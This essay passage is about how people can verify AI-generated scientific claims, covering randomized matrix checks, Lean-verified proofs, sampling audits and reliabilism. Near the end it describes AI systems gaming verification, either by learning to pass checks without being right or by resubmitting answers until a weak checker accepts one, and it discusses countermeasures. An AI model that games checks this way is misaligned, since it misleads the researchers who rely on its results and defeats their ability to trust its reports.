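The test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used very little text to reason and could not search the web. The labels are also only the researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model that shared the researchers' blind spots would therefore score better than one that did not. Skill at judging AI safety proposals may also transfer poorly to proposals about catalysts or ice sheets.

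Models do much better when they can see experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to design the next one. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing for its experiments than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and every task has a score that shows whether an idea worked. A scientist waiting months for a measurement would have to rely more on the judgement that TASTE tests.

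### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists report that AI gives them more to check. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk, and many spent substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. The time estimates are self-reported, and several of the paper's authors work for Google, which sells AI tools. The survey also didn't measure how many of the extra hypotheses were worth testing.

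A Kosmos report takes a long time to check because each discovery in it draws on eight or nine agent tasks. A report with three or four discoveries therefore draws on about 30. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. If all 30 tasks were data analyses, an expert would need about 60 hours to redo them, five times as long as the longest Kosmos run.

Scientists don't seem to question most AI answers, at least not in the same conversation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They may have checked other answers elsewhere, for example by running the code, and many requests probably needed no check. The messages also don't show whether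 the scientists found the errors when they followed up.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to the same pressure. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools let people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader.

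For 2027, STOC allows each author to appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names and make their papers public, and one of them must explain the work in a 20-to-30-minute video. Both authors and reviewers may use language models. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This makes sense for a conference, where people have to present and discuss their results. If every paper on the list remained, the videos would total at least 555 hours, so most reviewers will probably watch them only when they have doubts.

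A good talk is evidence that the author understands the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is right. An author who learned a proof from an AI system may explain it clearly and still miss the same gap the system missed. Theoretical computer scientists can have a computer check some proofs line by line, but a chemist whose AI agent predicts a better catalyst has to make and test it.

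## Checking AI-generated claims without repeating the work

Some results are much easier to check than to find. If an AI system splits a 300-digit number into two factors, anyone can multiply them and compare the product with the original number, without knowing how the system found them or how often it is right. People can keep up with such results however fast a system produces them. Most scientific claims lack such a good check, so they need some mixture of expert judgement, spot checks and experiments.

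### Hard to find, easy to check

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and solvers and neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose a system claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones and tests whether

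$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the test takes about 3n², compared with n³ for multiplying A by B in the usual way. Here is a small example with one mistake:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (0, 1), the left side of the test is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the test detects the error. The column (1, 1) also reveals it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, because they multiply the wrong entry by zero. The test therefore catches this mistake half the time.

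Comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of 0s and 1s catches any wrong C with probability at least 1/2. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. With every other entry of r fixed, row i of Dr is some number s if the jth entry of r is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely choices reveals the error.

Each new random column at least halves the chance of missing the error. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

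The guarantee holds whatever caused the error, as long as the checker picks r after C is fixed. If the checker always used (1, 0), the wrong product above would pass every time. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when C is right, and a checker who tolerates small differences will miss small errors. The residual checks described earlier also save work, because substituting a solution into an equation is easier than solving it, but they lack this guarantee.

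In October 2026, an AI system solved a cryptographic puzzle whose answer is easy to check. The US government published a set of standard elliptic curves in 2000, which many programs use for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers that determine the curves without explaining their origin. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave it a backdoor. The usual, more innocent story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had turned a joke sentence into a number with a scrambling function and then forgotten the sentence. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for the answer (Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

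*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, and it found the answer in less than 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to confirm this. To get the seed for the curve P-256, the program starts the generator from the clock time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and splits the output into 20-byte blocks. The 1,842nd block is the published seed.

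A chance match is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 blocks for each second gives about 630 billion candidates. A 20-byte seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance that any candidate would match an unrelated seed is less than one in 10³⁶. Six starting times account for ten published seeds.

The same runs produced 11 seeds that meet all the known criteria but never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda could not find out why. The check therefore shows how the NSA generated the seeds, but not how it chose among them. Valsorda needs a further argument to rule out a backdoor. Even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. A technique that two cryptographers had proposed for hiding a weakness used 70 bits, or about a trillion times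 as many options. The argument is strong, but readers have to follow the reasoning and can't check it just by rerunning a program.

### What a computer checks in a proof

Mathematicians can also verify proofs by writing them in a form that a program such as Lean checks step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, apart from the small risk of a bug in Lean. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one the author announced.

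The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. If the file stated only the n = 4 case, which Fermat proved in the 17th century, Lean would accept a correct proof even though it established much less than the full theorem.

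OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

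Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a classification with a wrong list of groups would probably be false and so impossible to prove. But a working proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that leaves out some of the groups the theorem should cover.

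Even running the check can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Xena's author tried to check it, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof about Yang–Mills theory required much more expert judgement. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof is meant to show that a version without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Lausson (2026) reports in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that it is 1,147 pages long.

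Lean could check the proof's steps, so the committee concentrated on what the proof established. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. They found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed. OpenAI had not chosen these tests, so passing them is better evidence than the original theorem. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on, which a proof checker can't detect.

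In engineering terms, the computer did the verification and the committee did something close to validation. Engineers validate a model against measurements, whereas the committee compared a formal statement with what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. Experiments have to show whether the theory describes nature.

The committee at first kept the proof private while checking it, which frustrated many mathematicians. It announced the release of the Lean proof on 9 November, with part still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On 25 November it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked the material as unassessed and identified the problems it already knew about. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets experts publish a result with an account of what it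 establishes, but they want the physics community to set that policy.

Shared libraries could reduce this work, because once experts have checked a definition, later theorems can use it without another review. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians. It recommends that subject experts guide the construction of such libraries and that formal proof supplement existing practice.

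### Auditing a random sample

Most claims from AI research agents are not theorems, and many cannot be checked quickly. If people can recompute the claims, but only slowly, they can check a random sample.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 claims, and a checker recomputes 60 of them and finds no errors. If 5 percent of the claims were wrong, the chance of a faultless sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A higher error rate would make it even less likely. The checker can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. In general, to show that the rate is below p, the number of faultless checks n has to satisfy

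$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

The last column below uses the two hours that Mitchener and colleagues assume an expert needs for one data analysis.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Faultless checks needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 118 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 598 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 hours |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of claims, so 299 checks are enough for 10,000 claims or for 10 million. This makes audits attractive when AI systems produce results faster than people can recompute them. But a 1 percent error rate in 10 million claims means 100,000 wrong claims, and the audit doesn't show which they are.

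If one of the 60 claims is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises from about 5 to 7.7 percent. A checker who wants to allow for one error and still keep the limit below 5 percent has to plan for 93 checks. The number of checks has to be set in advance, because someone who keeps drawing new samples of 60 until one has no errors will eventually succeed even if far more than 5 percent of the claims are wrong.

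The limit applies only to the population the checker sampled. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claims are wrong, and a laboratory picks the 50 most promising for experiments. As in any search, the most promising claims are more likely to be wrong. If 25 of the 100 errors are among those 50, half the experiments will fail, even though an audit of all 10,000 would correctly put the error rate at about 1 percent. The laboratory should audit the claims it plans to use, and with only 50, it may be best to recheck them all.

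The population also changes when the developer updates the agent or a user gives it a new kind of task. An audit of last month's calculations on oxides doesn't cover this month's calculations on proteins, for the same reason that conformal intervals lose their guarantee when the new cases differ from the old ones.

A result also counts as faultless if the checker missed its errors. If the checker misses one error in five at random, 60 faultless results put the limit at about 6 percent instead of 5. If the agent and the checker use the same flawed solver, the audit will miss the errors from that flaw however large the sample is.

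### Borrowing from engineering

Engineers' other methods could help with claims that are hard to recompute, but using them to check AI-generated claims is still only a proposal. Suppose an agent claims that a new alloy stays strong at 700 degrees Celsius. People who want to use the claim could start by stating the context of use. VVUQ 40's principle of matching evidence to risk applies whether a person or an agent wrote the claim, so a quick check may be enough to decide which alloy to melt next, but building a turbine blade requires measurements from several batches.

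Researchers could also have the agent register its predictions before anyone makes the measurements, as in a blind test. This can quickly expose badly overconfident intervals. If an agent gives 90 percent intervals for 20 alloys and only 12 measured values fall inside them, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. With true 90 percent coverage and independent errors, 12 or fewer values would fall inside only about 4 times in 10,000.

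A second solver or laboratory helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If two solvers are each wrong in 5 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 0.25 percent of cases. But if four-fifths of each solver's errors come from an approximation they share, both will be wrong in about 4 percent of cases, so the second solver adds very little. Users should therefore check what two solvers have in common before counting their agreement as evidence.

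Results would also be easier to check if they came with the data and records behind them. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* proposes a format for simulation data in which each item would include the original observation, the full simulation set-up, the solver's output, the quantity of interest and a record of the verification and validation work. It would also list outside factors that might have affected the observation, such as camera calibration. A reviewer could then, for example, change the load on a simulated bracket, rerun the solver and see whether the claimed effect appears.

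The proposal builds on a system of AI agents that turns a photograph of an object into a simulation and a report, which a qualified expert must inspect and sign. The record is useful only if its contents are correct. When the system has only one photograph, the agents estimate the uncertainty ranges themselves, and nobody has calibrated those estimates against measurements. Including them in the record could make them look more official than they are.

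Researchers could test whether any of these methods reduce errors by randomly assigning AI-generated claims to two groups and applying the method to only one. Independent experts who did not know which group a claim came from would then check the accepted claims from both groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 accepted claims per group. They should also count the correct claims rejected in each group, because a method could lower the error rate by accepting very few claims.

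### Where the comparison with surrogates breaks down

An engineer can list the inputs of a critical-heat-flux model and see that a new tube is wider than any in the training data. A general research agent's claims have no fixed list of inputs, and there is no obvious way to measure how similar a claim about a gene is to one about an alloy. A user therefore can't easily tell whether a new claim resembles the ones that passed an audit.

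Narrowing the task partly solves this problem. If an agent only calculates the energies of oxides, its users can describe each claim by its elements, structure and solver settings, and set limits on all three. A company that wants an agent to answer any scientific question would have to give up much of this precision or audit each kind of task separately.

A more serious difference is that developers may train an AI system against the check, rewarding it for every answer that passes. The system may then learn to produce answers that pass without being right. A flow solver doesn't change in response to its validation tests unless someone edits it.

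This can happen even without training, if an agent keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose an agent works on 1,000 problems and gets 100 right. The checker accepts all the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones, so 145 answers pass, and 69 percent of those are right. Now suppose the agent can submit up to 20 different answers to each of the other 900 problems, and all of these answers are wrong. If each answer has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the checker will accept a wrong answer to about 577 of these problems. Only 15 percent of the accepted answers are then right, although the checker's error rate for each answer hasn't changed.

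This would barely affect Freivalds' test. With 20 fresh rounds for each submission, the expected number of wrong matrix products passing in those 18,000 attempts would be less than 0.02. For weaker checks, users can limit the number of attempts and require the agent to report all of them. Developers can also keep some checks out of training and compare the agent's pass rates on the two sets. If an agent passes 95 percent of the checks it trained on but only 70 percent of equally difficult ones it has never seen, the higher figure is a poor guide to its accuracy.

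### Language models as checkers

Using AI to check AI would save a lot of time. Language models are relatively well suited to checking whether a simulation follows a standard, the subject of the NASA talk at ASME's May 2026 symposium. A standard has written criteria, so a model can cite the passage that supports each rating, and a person can check that passage quickly.

A compliant report can still be inaccurate, and the problem of self-reported evidence remains. The symposium programme lists the NASA work as a presentation without a paper. Other groups could test such a checker by having experienced assessors rate the same reports without seeing the model's ratings. They could also remove the validation results from a report and see whether the model lowers its rating.

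Two language models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. Suppose each judges whether 1,000 claims are true and is wrong on about 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 claims and both will be right on about 810, so when they agree, they will be wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. If 60 of their errors are the same, they will agree on 920 claims and be wrong on about 6.5 percent of those. A laboratory can measure this overlap on claims with known answers before it relies on a second model, but the overlap may differ for new kinds of claims.

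*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* suggests that a simulation system with a long validation record could eventually review another system's work, and that this would work best when both handle the same kind of physics. If a system built for solid mechanics reviewed a climate simulation, its checks would no longer apply, and its approval might only reflect misconceptions shared by the two systems' language models, a "shared-LLM artefact". Even for familiar physics, the proposal calls for different language models, measurements that neither system has seen, and a professional's signature. So far only the first stage exists, in which a human expert does the reviewing.

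### Is a reliable process enough?

Someone who accepts an AI-generated claim because it passed such checks may still not know why it is true. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described this problem for computer simulations in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. A simulation with 10¹⁵ operations is an obvious candidate, since reading them all at one per second would take about 30 million years.

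Humphreys argued that traditional accounts of scientific knowledge assume a human can follow the reasoning, and that simulations need a different account. He did not conclude that people should distrust simulations.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following each step. They draw on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether the result survives changes to the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Most of the evidence that engineers collect falls into one of these categories.

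One difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable. Suppose an agent makes 980 routine calculations, all correct, and 20 interpretations, of which 10 are correct. The agent is right 99 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on interpretations. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly. A defender of reliabilism can reply that the context of use helps to choose the description, so a scientist who wants to rely on an interpretation should look at the agent's record on interpretations. This works reasonably well for large, familiar categories, but a scientist who also narrows the category by subject, method and version of the agent may soon have no record to consult.

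Critics can also object that people need a way to know the process is reliable. If they check an opaque agent with an opaque solver, and the solver with another opaque program, they may never reach anything they can assess themselves. A reliabilist can answer that a reliable process justifies a belief even if the believer can't prove that it is reliable. That may be an acceptable theory of knowledge, but a regulator approving a drug needs evidence of reliability. Engineers have a more practical answer: connect the opaque process to something people can inspect. Freivalds' test has a proof that fits in a paragraph, and a solver's predictions can be compared with measurements. Nobody can follow all 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof, but Lean checks them with a much smaller core program that experts can examine.

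The objection about understanding is harder to answer. A scientist who knows only that an agent is usually right may not be able to explain its result, build on it or notice when it stops making sense. Durán and Formanek can reply that justification and understanding are separate goals, and that scientists already trust instruments and colleagues whose work they couldn't reproduce. This seems right for claims like those in the agent's record. When a claim goes beyond that record, though, part of the justification comes from understanding. Even if an agent has correctly predicted the bowling ball's fall from every height up to 60 metres, we need a further reason to trust its answer for 100 metres.
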